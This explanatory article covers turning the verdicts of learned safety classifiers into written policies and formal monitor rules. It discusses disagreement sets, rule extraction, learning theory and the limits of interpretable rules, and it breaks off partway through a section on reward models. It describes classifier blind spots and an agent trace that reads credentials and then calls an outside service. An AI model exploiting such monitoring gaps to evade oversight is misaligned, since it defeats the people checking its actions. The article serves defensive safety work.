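# Turning the findings of learned safety classifiers into written rules

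## What learned classifiers and written rules are, and how one can inform the other

A learned safety classifier is a model trained on examples to mark content or actions as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use such classifiers to block messages, hold back replies or send conversations to a human reviewer. Most of these companies also keep written rules, which define what is unsafe in ordinary language or human-readable logic. The classifier and the rules sometimes disagree, although they should give the same result. In some of these cases, the classifier has correctly flagged something harmful that the people who wrote the rules didn't think to include.

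People are interested in turning what a classifier has learned into written rules because they can debate a rule and vote to change it, which they cannot do with several billion numerical weights. But doing so risks presenting an opaque judgment as a reasoned rule and giving it unwarranted authority.

### How a classifier learns

Training starts from a collection of cases, such as chat messages, each with a label: 1 for unsafe, 0 for safe. The labels come from annotators, who may be people or other models. The classifier turns each case *x* into a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's weights until the scores sit close to the labels. For a single case with label *y*, the usual measure of the distance is the cross-entropy:

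−[ *y* log *s(x)* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s(x)*) ]

This loss is near zero when the score matches the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. After training, the operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it.

This procedure does not give the classifier a policy. If the annotators worked from one, the classifier has to infer it from what the examples they labeled unsafe have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Sometimes there is hardly a policy to infer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular safety datasets, come with safe/unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines.

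Even when a policy exists, the labels can depart from it. Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that a definition detailed enough to settle the hard cases is too long for annotators to hold in mind, so they rely on intuition instead. An annotator who departs from the text may be careless, or may have recognised a harm that the text omits. The classifier is trained on both kinds of label and cannot distinguish them.

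Some developers tie the classifier more closely to written rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers set the written principles first and then generated the training data from them, including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. The finished model has still learned from examples, so how well it matches the principles still has to be tested.

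### Three forms of written rule

The most familiar form of written rule is the policy document. It can be very short. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, for example, defines harassment as "content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) use a fuller format in *CoPE*, a paper on a small model that reads policies and applies them. Their format includes a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples. They contrast a vague rule against offensive content about protected groups with a precise one that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups. Two careful readers of the vague rule can reach opposite verdicts. Precise rules take more words, though, and Berlin and Swanda's document on harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines.

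A constitution is a list of natural-language principles that developers use to train, judge or filter a model. One principle from *Constitutional AI* (2022) reads: "Please choose the assistant response that is as harmless and ethical as possible." A model applies it by comparing two candidate replies. (Berlin and Swanda call their 300-line text a constitution too, but in content it is a policy document.)

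Neither form yields a verdict until an executor turns the text into a decision. The executor is often a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Different executors can reach different verdicts from the same text. Berlin and Swanda gave the same harassment document to several models and counted how often each differed from Claude Opus 4.6 on whether a user intended harm. GPT-5.4 differed on 1.0 per 1,000 conversations, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano differed on 5.9.

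Formal monitors remove most of this variation. A formal monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions against a rule written in logic. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file system or a bank account. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can move money. The rule has a trigger (the agent is about to make a transfer), a check (the recipient is not a family member) and an enforcement (the program stops and asks the user to confirm). The check uses a predicate, a yes-or-no property of the case, called `is_to_family_member`. Once the predicate's value is known, the rule leaves nothing to interpret, but someone still has to write the code that decides who counts as family.

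### From disagreement to rule

The procedure for moving a finding from a classifier into any of these forms is a loop.

1. Run the classifier and the written rules on the same cases.
2. Collect the disagreement set, meaning the cases on which they give different verdicts.
3. Group those cases by what they have in common, since a useful rule covers a class of cases.
4. Have people judge cases from each group as harmful or innocent.
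5. Where a group contains real harm, draft a rule that covers it.
6. Test the draft on new cases, including innocent ones that look like the harmful ones.
7. Adopt the rule or reject it, and begin again with the revised set.

Collecting disagreements leaves people with much less to read. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a model label the same content under two wordings of one policy, then read only the items whose labels differed. Software can also help group the disagreements. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, took two classifiers, marked each case 1 where they disagreed and 0 where they agreed, and fitted a decision tree to those marks. Each branch that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule. In a synthetic loan-approval task, one such rule covered applicants with a salary above 170,824.88, an education level above 9.17 and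 an age of at most 129.62 (the researchers had artificially shifted the ages). Anyone can read that rule, but it shows only where the two models disagree, so people still have to work out which model is right and why.

Rule changes can be drafted in prose or found by automated search. Berlin and Swanda have a language model trace each disagreement to a section of the policy and propose an edit, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They then rerun the same test set to check whether the edit broke anything else. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates the drafting of rules for formal monitors. It starts with traces (recorded sequences of an agent's actions and their results) that users have marked safe or unsafe, and treats every trace the current rules get wrong as a counterexample. Suppose a rule blocks all destructive file commands, but users keep marking the deletion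 of temporary files as safe. The program searches for a predicate that separates these false alarms from the true hits, finds `is_temp_file`, and proposes it as an exception. It keeps the edit only if the score over all the traces improves.

Most published versions of the loop use a language model instead of a learned classifier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, for instance, describes experts who compare their own labels with those of a model given the policy. Because the experts and the model work from the same text, their labels will mostly differ where that text is unclear. A classifier that was never given the policy can differ from it anywhere, including on harms the policy doesn't cover.

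### Why the two disagree

When the classifier flags a case that the rules allow, the rules may have a gap or be ambiguous, or the classifier may be wrong.

Ma and colleagues describe a typical gap in written rules. An agent reads a file of credentials and then calls an outside web service. Each action is routine and no rule forbids either, but in sequence they may amount to theft. A classifier trained on whole traces could learn to flag the combination. If the harmful cases form a class, the existing rules don't cover it and a new rule is needed.

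A rule is ambiguous when readers apply a relevant clause differently. Oesterling and colleagues mention a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. The remedy is to clarify the clause, which they observe often means choosing between values. There is good evidence that disagreement points to this kind of problem in a text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave five OpenAI models scenarios that set two legitimate values against each other, and had three models judge the answers against OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five models in 9.7% of the scenarios where the answers diverged most, compared with 0.7% of those where they diverged least. When the researchers read the difficult scenarios, they found principles that contradict one another and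 wording open to several interpretations. The judges agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the thirteenfold difference.

Judges will disagree on some cases even when nobody has made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human coders and sorts texts by whether two of the humans agreed. The models agree with a third human much less on texts where the first two disagreed. Any disagreement set will include some cases of this kind.

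Classifiers also make errors of their own, both flagging safe cases and missing unsafe ones. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' hate-speech test, LlamaGuard3-8B had a precision of 88% and a recall of 64%, while ShieldGemma-9B had 68% and 98%. LlamaGuard3-8B therefore missed more than a third of the hate speech, and nearly a third of ShieldGemma-9B's flags were false alarms. The test labels follow Chakrabarti and colleagues' own policies, so some of these errors may reflect a different definition of hate speech. Berlin and Swanda's test found clearer errors. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano differed from Opus, it had over-flagged, reacting to harmful keywords and treating fictional characters as real victims. A classifier that has learned to match keywords will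 make the same mistake, which written rules should not copy.

When the rules flag a case that the classifier passes, the rules may lack an exception, a clause may be unclear, or the classifier may have missed a real harm.

People can disagree on these questions even when they have written definitions to follow. Berlin and Swanda gave three annotators the full definitions and 392 test conversations. The annotators disagreed about whether the user intended harm in 2.3% of conversations for hate speech and 30.1% for non-violent crime, which is a far broader category.

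### Fidelity and correctness

The standard measure of how well rules describe a model is fidelity, the share of cases on which the two give the same verdict. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets it beside accuracy. Write *R(x)* for the verdict of the rules, *N(x)* for that of the trained model and *h(x)* for the right answer:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[ *R(x)* ≠ *N(x)* ]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[ *R(x)* ≠ *h(x)* ]

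When the model gets a case wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity to the model. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Rules meant to show how a network behaves should be judged by fidelity regardless of accuracy, while rules meant to serve as a good, readable decision procedure should be judged by accuracy instead. A policy team mostly wants the good procedure, but it also needs fidelity to learn how much of the classifier's finding a draft has captured.

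Fidelity can be misleading when harms are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and the written rules flag 800 of those and nothing else. The two agree on 999,800 conversations, so fidelity is 99.98%, but the rules miss 200 of the 1,000 that the classifier flagged. Reviewers read those 200 and find that 120 are harmful and 80 are innocent. A new rule that copied the classifier perfectly would wrongly flag those 80.

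A draft more selective than that copy catches 110 of the 120 harmful conversations, wrongly flags 10 of the 80 innocent ones and leaves everything else alone. The last column of the table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), assuming that the 800 are all harmful and that there are no harmful conversations outside the 1,000.

| Rules | Fidelity, all cases | Fidelity, the 200 | Correct, the 200 | F1 |
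|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 99.98% | 0% | 40% | 0.93 |
| Perfect copy of the classifier | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.96 |
| Selective draft | 99.992% | 60% | 90% | 0.99 |

Overall fidelity is nearly the same for all three, but it differs widely on the disagreement set, where the draft with the lower fidelity is the better rule. Fidelity therefore has to be measured on the disagreement set, and correctness has to be measured separately, using human judgment. The perfect copy has a higher F1 than the existing rules, but people still have to decide whether 120 more catches are worth 80 wrongly blocked conversations.

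Experiments on real data show the same pattern. On the ELEC2 dataset, Rida and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed only slightly. In the three settings with the finest trees, their rules were 93% to 95% accurate at predicting whether the two classifiers would agree, but found only 25% to 40% of the disagreements. The most accurate setting, which averaged two rules, found the fewest. Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports significant gaps in fidelity between subgroups of the data.

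The disagreement set cannot contain a harm that both the classifier and the rules miss. In the example, 999,000 conversations passed both. If reviewers drew 500 of them at random and found one harmful conversation, that would suggest about 2,000 among the 999,000, far more than the 120. A single find would be weak evidence, but the possibility is a reason to read some of the cases on which the classifier and the rules agree. Berlin and Swanda sample this way, taking 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives per category and then weighting each group by its share of real traffic.

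### Human labels and classifier labels

Many experiments in this field learn rules from human labels, without a safety classifier. The same methods apply when a classifier supplies the labels, because a rule-learning program takes in cases and verdicts from any source. Oesterling and colleagues fitted their rule-like models first to labels from language models, then to labels from people. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) describes how to imitate an opaque model by training a readable one on its predictions instead of the true labels. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, uses the established term "pedagogical" for methods that treat a network as a black box in this way.

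The source of the labels still affects how good the rules are. A classifier's labels reflect its annotators' mistakes and any others it has learned. But a classifier can label as many new cases as a researcher invents, including pairs that differ in a single detail, and few teams could afford to pay human annotators to do that.

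## Which rules can in theory be recovered from a classifier's answers

Often people can only submit cases to a classifier and read its verdicts. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a program can infer from examples, shows how much of a rule they can recover this way. The results depend heavily on how rare the important cases are and on the vocabulary available for writing the rule.

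### Learning by asking questions

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined the two kinds of question that much of this theory relies on. In a membership query, the learner submits one case and gets back yes or no. For a classifier, this means running it on one input. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole candidate rule and gets back yes if the rule matches the target on every possible case. Otherwise, the learner gets a counterexample, which is a case where the two differ.

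The year before, Angluin had published an algorithm, L*, that uses both kinds of query to recover any finite automaton exactly. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves from state to state according to a table, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. Rules about the order of an agent's actions often have this form.

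Suppose a classifier perfectly follows the rule that a trace is unsafe if the agent reads a credentials file and at any later point calls an outside web service, and that the only actions are *read* and *call*. The algorithm keeps a list of openings, which lead to different states, and a list of endings, which tell those states apart.

1. It starts with the empty trace. The classifier passes the empty trace, *read* alone and *call* alone, so the first candidate has one state and flags nothing.
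2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample *read, call*.
3. The candidate had treated *read* as if nothing had happened. Adding *call* to each shows the difference, since *call* alone is safe and *read, call* is not. The algorithm adds *read* to the openings and *call* to the endings.
4. The trace *read, call* matches neither opening, because the classifier flags it already. It becomes a third opening.
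5. Every further action now leads back to one of the three, and a second equivalence query confirms the result.

| Opening | Verdict as it stands | Verdict after one more *call* |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | safe | safe |
| *read* | safe | unsafe |
| *read, call* | unsafe | unsafe |

The three rows are the three states of the automaton. Finding them took two equivalence queries and membership queries on eleven different traces.

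This run follows the version of the algorithm in the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, which also derive how many queries it needs in general. If the smallest automaton has *n* states, there are *k* kinds of action, and the longest counterexample has length *c*, the algorithm needs at most *n* equivalence queries and about *n*²(1 + *k*) + *n* log₂ *c* membership queries. For 50 states, 20 kinds of action and counterexamples of up to 1,000 actions, that is about 53,000 membership queries, which a computer can handle easily. The algorithm may also need up to 50 equivalence queries, which nobody can answer for a large network.

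### Sampling in place of the equivalence query

To answer an equivalence query, someone would have to compare the candidate with the classifier on every possible input, and there are about 10²³⁵ sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Membership queries alone are not enough, because infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. Even with a finite list of candidates, the search can be impractical. If a classifier flags exactly one combination of 24 yes-or-no properties, Angluin's argument shows that a program testing combinations one at a time may get 16,777,215 "safe" answers before it can identify the flagged one.

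Angluin's own substitute was random sampling, in which the program runs the candidate and the classifier on randomly drawn cases. If they differ on one, that case is the counterexample, and if they agree on all of them, the program accepts the candidate. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses this method to extract grammars from transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. An earlier method searched the network's internal state for counterexamples, so it worked only on recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence step by step.

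Sampling gives up certainty, but the remaining risk is easy to calculate. Suppose a fixed rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a share *e* of all cases. The chance that it agrees on one random case is then below 1 − *e*, and the chance that it agrees on *m* independent cases is below (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*em*). To keep this chance below *d*, it is enough that

*m* ≥ ln(1/*d*) / *e*

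With *e* and *d* both at 0.05, 60 cases are enough. If the rule agrees with the classifier on all 60, its error is below 5% with 95% confidence. Error here means the rate at which the rule disagrees with the classifier, which is one minus fidelity.

The calculation assumes that someone fixed the rule before drawing the cases. A program that looks through many rules and keeps one that fits has many chances to be lucky. If there are *H* rules to choose from, the chance that at least one bad rule survives is at most *H* exp(−*em*), so the requirement becomes

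*m* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

A conjunction is a rule that flags a case when it meets every condition on a list. With 24 predicates, a conjunction can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3²⁴ possible rules, or about 282 billion. The number of cases needed to recover the rule stays small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules.

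| Rules to choose from | Error allowed | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 5% | 60 |
| One conjunction, 24 predicates | 5% | 588 |
| One conjunction, 48 predicates | 5% | 1,115 |
| Ten conjunctions joined by "or", 24 predicates | 5% | 5,334 |
| One conjunction, 24 predicates | 0.01% | about 294,000 |

An algorithm such as L* tests a new candidate after every failure, so it has to divide the allowed risk, *d*, among the tests. Da Silva and Yovine allow *d*/2 for the first test, *d*/4 for the next and so on, so the total never exceeds *d*. At 5% error and 95% confidence, the first test takes 74 cases and the fiftieth takes 754. The process may never end if no finite automaton matches the classifier, so *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) sets a maximum number of rounds.

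### Rare harms and directed search

A 5% error rate is a poor target when harm is rare, because a rule that flags nothing can meet it. This is why the last row of the table matters most to a safety team.

Blind spots pose the same difficulty. Suppose one covers 200 conversations in a million. The chance that *m* random conversations all miss it is (1 − 0.0002)^*m*, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 15,000 conversations. Collecting 20 examples from which to draft a rule would take about 100,000 on average.

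These figures are for random sampling, and the bounds for choosing among rules also allow for the worst case. Directed search can greatly reduce the number of conversations people must read. If the classifier flags all 200 conversations and the written rules pass them, all 200 are in the disagreement set, so people read hundreds of conversations instead of many thousands.

Membership queries allow another directed search, which Angluin adapted from an earlier algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with a flagged case and a list of its properties. It removes each property in turn, reruns the classifier, and restores the property only if the classifier no longer flags the case. After one pass, the remaining properties form one clause of the rule. With 24 predicates, this takes at most 24 runs, so a rule with ten clauses takes at most 240, plus 11 equivalence queries or the samples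 that replace them.

The method works only if adding a property never turns an unsafe case into a safe one, so a rule with exceptions must be reworded first. Someone must also be able to construct the altered cases. Angluin doubted that a program could easily produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it wanted to test. A language model can rewrite a message without its threat, but it may also change the tone. If the verdict then changes, it is unclear which edit caused it.

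In theory, too, rules are easier to learn when the learner can invent cases. The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) describes efficient methods for learning lists of conjunctions joined by "or" when the inputs are spread evenly and the learner can make membership queries, which ask for the classifier's answer on any input the learner chooses. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time program can do the same from random examples alone, even for fairly small lists, if a lattice problem used in cryptography is as hard as the paper assumes.

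A directed search can't provide an estimate of how common something is. Da Silva and Yovine searched for strings that a network accepts although no grammar of the assumed type could. One such string refutes the assumption, but finding none is weak evidence for it, because they did not draw the strings at random.

### Why the shortest rule is hard to find

The sampling bounds give the number of cases needed to pick out a good rule, but a program still has to find that rule among billions. This is easy for a single conjunction. The program starts with every possible condition and removes each one that a flagged case fails to meet. Most policies need several conjunctions joined by "or", a form called disjunctive normal form (DNF), and these rules are harder to find.

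According to Feldman's *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries*, W. V. Quine posed the problem of finding the shortest DNF in 1952, and Masek proved it NP-complete in 1979. This means that no known method is fast on every instance, and that such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simpler proof. The problem is NP-complete even when the program already has the right verdict for every combination of predicates, so more queries would not help.

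In practice, programs often use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the conjunction that covers the most flagged combinations not yet covered and no safe ones. With 24 predicates, the resulting formula is at most about 17 times as long as the shortest one. Allender and colleagues constructed cases in which the greedy formula is longer than the shortest by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of combinations.

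Decision trees, which test one predicate at a time, are no easier. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that finding a smallest tree by querying a model is NP-hard, even if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed share of cases. The paper is motivated by the task of turning an accurate but inscrutable model into a readable one. Its proof begins with a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and a function that flags an input when it names exactly the two ends of one line. An enlarged version of this function has a small tree if a few points touch every line, and only large trees otherwise. A program that always found the smallest tree would therefore also find how few points can touch every line, which is a known NP-hard problem. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that even finding a tree within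 any fixed multiple of the smallest size is NP-hard.

The proofs rely on functions built to be difficult, and a real classifier may be easier. Still, a search that returns a rule with 40 clauses doesn't show that the classifier's behaviour is complicated, because the search may have missed a version with five clauses.

### Length against fidelity

A team can also shorten a rule by letting it disagree with the classifier more often. How much more often depends on the distribution of cases. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) measure a rule's length by the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of tests that any case goes through. They prove that, for simple tests, there are only three possibilities: trees built from the tests cannot approximate the classifier to every accuracy; they can, but no limit on depth holds for all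 distributions of cases; or one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

In one example, a classifier flags every point inside a ball, and the tree's tests are straight cuts. The tree needs more and more cuts when cases crowd around the ball's surface, but a fixed number is enough when a margin around the surface contains no cases. This suggests that if a policy team sends borderline cases to human reviewers, the rule for the remaining cases can be much shorter. However, a tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read. With 24 predicates the depth never exceeds 24, but a tree of that depth can have more than 16 million branches.

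A program can balance a rule's length against its agreement with the classifier by minimising the number of disagreements plus a penalty for each clause. If the penalty equals ten disagreements per million cases, the program keeps a clause that corrects 200 cases per million and drops one that corrects five, even if those five are the most serious harms in the data. The remedy is to weight cases by severity before fitting the rule.

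### Properties that the rule cannot name

Angluin called the choice of description language "crucial to the success of a learning method" and assumed that the language could express the target, but nobody can assume this when the target is a safety classifier.

Suppose that in 1,000 traces an agent reads credentials and then calls an outside service. The classifier flags 300 of them and passes 700, because it has picked up on whether the service belongs to the user's employer. If no predicate records who owns the service and the traces agree on every other predicate, then all 1,000 look identical to the rule. It has to flag all of them or none, so it disagrees with the classifier at least 300 times. In general, if *v* stands for a combination of predicate values, the lowest possible error is

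Σ_*v* min( Pr[*v* and flagged], Pr[*v* and passed] )

Only a new predicate can lower this figure, so more data or better search will not help. The same limit applies to AutoSpec, the program for repairing formal monitors, which draws its predicates from a library. A team can see where its vocabulary fails by looking for cases that match on every predicate but get opposite verdicts. People can then read those cases and try to name the difference.

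An extraction program can also miss some of a network's behaviour because of the form of rule it is designed to produce. Da Silva and Yovine examined an algorithm that learns only grammars with properly matched brackets. When it checks a sequence with unmatched brackets, it records "no" without running the network. On one transformer trained on matched brackets, this produced an automaton with two states. When the researchers ran the network on unmatched sequences too, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. Both automata yielded the same grammar, because grammars of that type cannot express the additional behaviour.

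Ordinary language has a far larger vocabulary than any list of predicates. A drafter can write "a service that the user's employer does not control" without waiting for a programmer to define it, but someone then has to decide what counts as control.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why there will always be more such decisions to make. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share only some features with the plain cases. Hart called this uncertainty in general words their open texture. Friedrich Waismann had introduced the term in 1945, as Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart*.

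More careful drafting reduces the uncertainty but doesn't end it, because definitions and rules of interpretation also use general words. Hart also thought that a complete rule would be undesirable. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen case arises, they haven't decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but they hadn't weighed quiet against children's play. Hart wrote that people could settle every case in advance if the world had a finite number of known features.

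A formal monitor with 24 predicates works as if those predicates covered everything relevant to a decision. This makes it predictable, but it also means that unforeseen cases are decided without anyone having considered them. For example, the money-transfer rule in AgentSpec either counts a foster child or a former spouse as a family member or doesn't, even if the programmer who defined "family member" never thought about either.

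When a rule uses a vague word, whoever applies the rule has to decide which cases the word covers. Hart says that they can only ask whether the new case resembles the plain ones closely enough in relevant respects. With a constitution, a language model usually makes this decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes researchers who had tried a principle about what is good for humanity and worried that it left the interpretation to the AI. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave 56 constitutional rules to five models, and for 20 of the rules the models disagreed on more than half of the scenarios.

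How closely a rule in ordinary language matches a classifier depends on both the text and the executor that applies it. "Flag anything manipulative" might match a classifier on 95% of cases because the executor learned from similar labels, while the sentence contributes almost nothing. A team can check this by trying other executors and running the same executor without the rule.

Hart also compares a father who tells his son that men take off their hats in church with one who takes off his own hat and says "look". The boy who only watches has to guess which details matter, and a classifier that learns from labeled cases is in a similar position. Hart thinks that in doubtful cases even a rule stated in words works much like an example, because the words identify the plain case and the reader has to judge whether another case is similar enough. Borderline examples in a policy can therefore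 help, but they will have borderline cases of their own.

None of this makes the decisions arbitrary. As Dajović notes in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Hart later accepted that a rule's agreed purpose can settle some cases that its words leave open. That is a good reason to write down the purpose beside the rule. Logic can also check part of a judgment that it can't make in full. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, proposes verifying that an argument covers every required factor in the right order, even where the factors are open-textured.

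Hart's explanation of why some rules work well can help sort a classifier's findings. A ban on killing can be a firm rule because few circumstances change people's judgment of a killing, and the law can list most of them, such as self-defence. Negligence depends on so many details that the law requires only "due care" and lets courts decide what that meant in each case. A firm rule with a few exceptions will probably work for a group of cases if reviewers reach the same verdict on nearly all of them, even when other details vary. If their verdicts shift with the details, the draft will need a word like "reasonable", and the policy team will have to decide who gets to apply it.

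## Experiments that extract rules from trained networks

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks decades ago, when a typical network had a few dozen units and predicted heart disease or recognised stretches of DNA. *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) divides the methods by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to the outputs it gives for a set of cases. Decompositional methods examine the network's units and weights and derive a rule for each unit.

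Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 3, and switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 5. It needs at least two "yes" inputs to switch on, so its rule is "at least two of the three". A decompositional program writes such a rule for every hidden unit and then substitutes those rules into the rule for the output. This is practical for small networks whose units are nearly always fully on or off. A single unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion input combinations to consider.

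### Growing a tree by asking questions

TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, builds a decision tree that imitates the trained network. Craven and Shavlik described it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996).

1. TREPAN starts with a single leaf that covers every case and carries the network's most common verdict.
2. It picks the leaf to split next by multiplying the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the leaf and the network disagree.
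3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach that leaf, it makes up more. It draws a value for each feature at random, keeps to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and has the network label the results.
4. It finds the single condition that best separates the network's verdicts, then tries adding conditions or raising the number that must hold. The result is a test of the form "*m* of these *n* conditions".
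5. It stops when the cases in each leaf nearly all get the same verdict, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

A test such as "at least three of these six warning signs" fits on one line, but the same rule takes 20 conjunctions when written with only "and" and "or".

Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to extract decision trees from networks trained on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The trees had roughly 9 to 12 tests each and agreed with the networks on about 86% to 96% of cases. They were a few points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program. On one of the DNA tasks, C4.5's tree had more than a hundred tests, while TREPAN's had about ten.

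TREPAN's method for choosing which leaf to split suits common cases better than rare ones. A blind spot of 200 conversations in a million can add at most 0.0002 to a leaf's priority. A leaf that a tenth of all conversations reach has a priority of 0.001 even if it already agrees with the network 99% of the time, so TREPAN would split that leaf first. A safety team would do better to run TREPAN on the disagreement set, where the rare harm makes up a larger share.

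### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) combined the pedagogical and decompositional approaches in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They used L*, the algorithm that learns an automaton from queries, and answered its equivalence queries by looking inside the network. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one symbol to the next. Their program divides the possible lists into a few regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rough automaton. It compares this automaton with L*'s candidate, and when the two differ on a sequence, it runs the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the candidate is wrong, the program returns the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits a region and compares again.

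The method recovered the correct automata for the Tomita grammars, seven small artificial languages that researchers often use as a test. It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network classified email addresses perfectly on its training and test data, but the method soon found strings it got wrong, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. Such counterexamples can be useful to a safety team even if the method never produces a readable automaton.

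### Why text is harder

TREPAN's trees are readable because their inputs already have names, such as a patient's blood pressure. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and few tokens show on their own whether a message is harmful. A tree that tests for the word "kill" would not distinguish a threat from a question about killing a computer process. TREPAN also relies on made-up cases, but choosing each word of a message at random mostly produces nonsense, and the classifier's verdicts on nonsense reveal little about how it judges real messages.

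Automata scale poorly. L* needs about 53,000 membership queries for the 20 kinds of action in the earlier example, but about 125 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even if the automaton has only 50 states, which is far too few to describe English.

Decompositional methods can draw on many units, but a rule such as "unit 2,071 and unit 388" is useful only to someone who knows what those units respond to. Newer methods therefore start by looking inside the network for concepts that people can understand and use to write rules.

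### Finding a vocabulary with sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A single number in the list can respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores them in overlapping combinations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. Its encoder turns the hidden state *x* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the few that remain. In one common version:

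*z* = TopK( *W*_enc (*x* − *b*) )

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

*W*_enc and *W*_dec are tables of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and a feature's direction is the pattern of numbers it adds to the rebuilt hidden state. Because only a few features can be active at once, training tends to produce features that each capture something recurrent in text. The procedure does not name the features or guarantee that a person would recognise what they capture.

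Some researchers doubt that this second network is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of image models, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it also holds for language models, a rule could refer to the network's own neurons.

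### Reward models with readable parts

Two studies have put sparse autoencoders inside reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores in training. A reward model closely resembles a safety classifier, but it learns from pairs of replies and covers helpfulness as well as safety.

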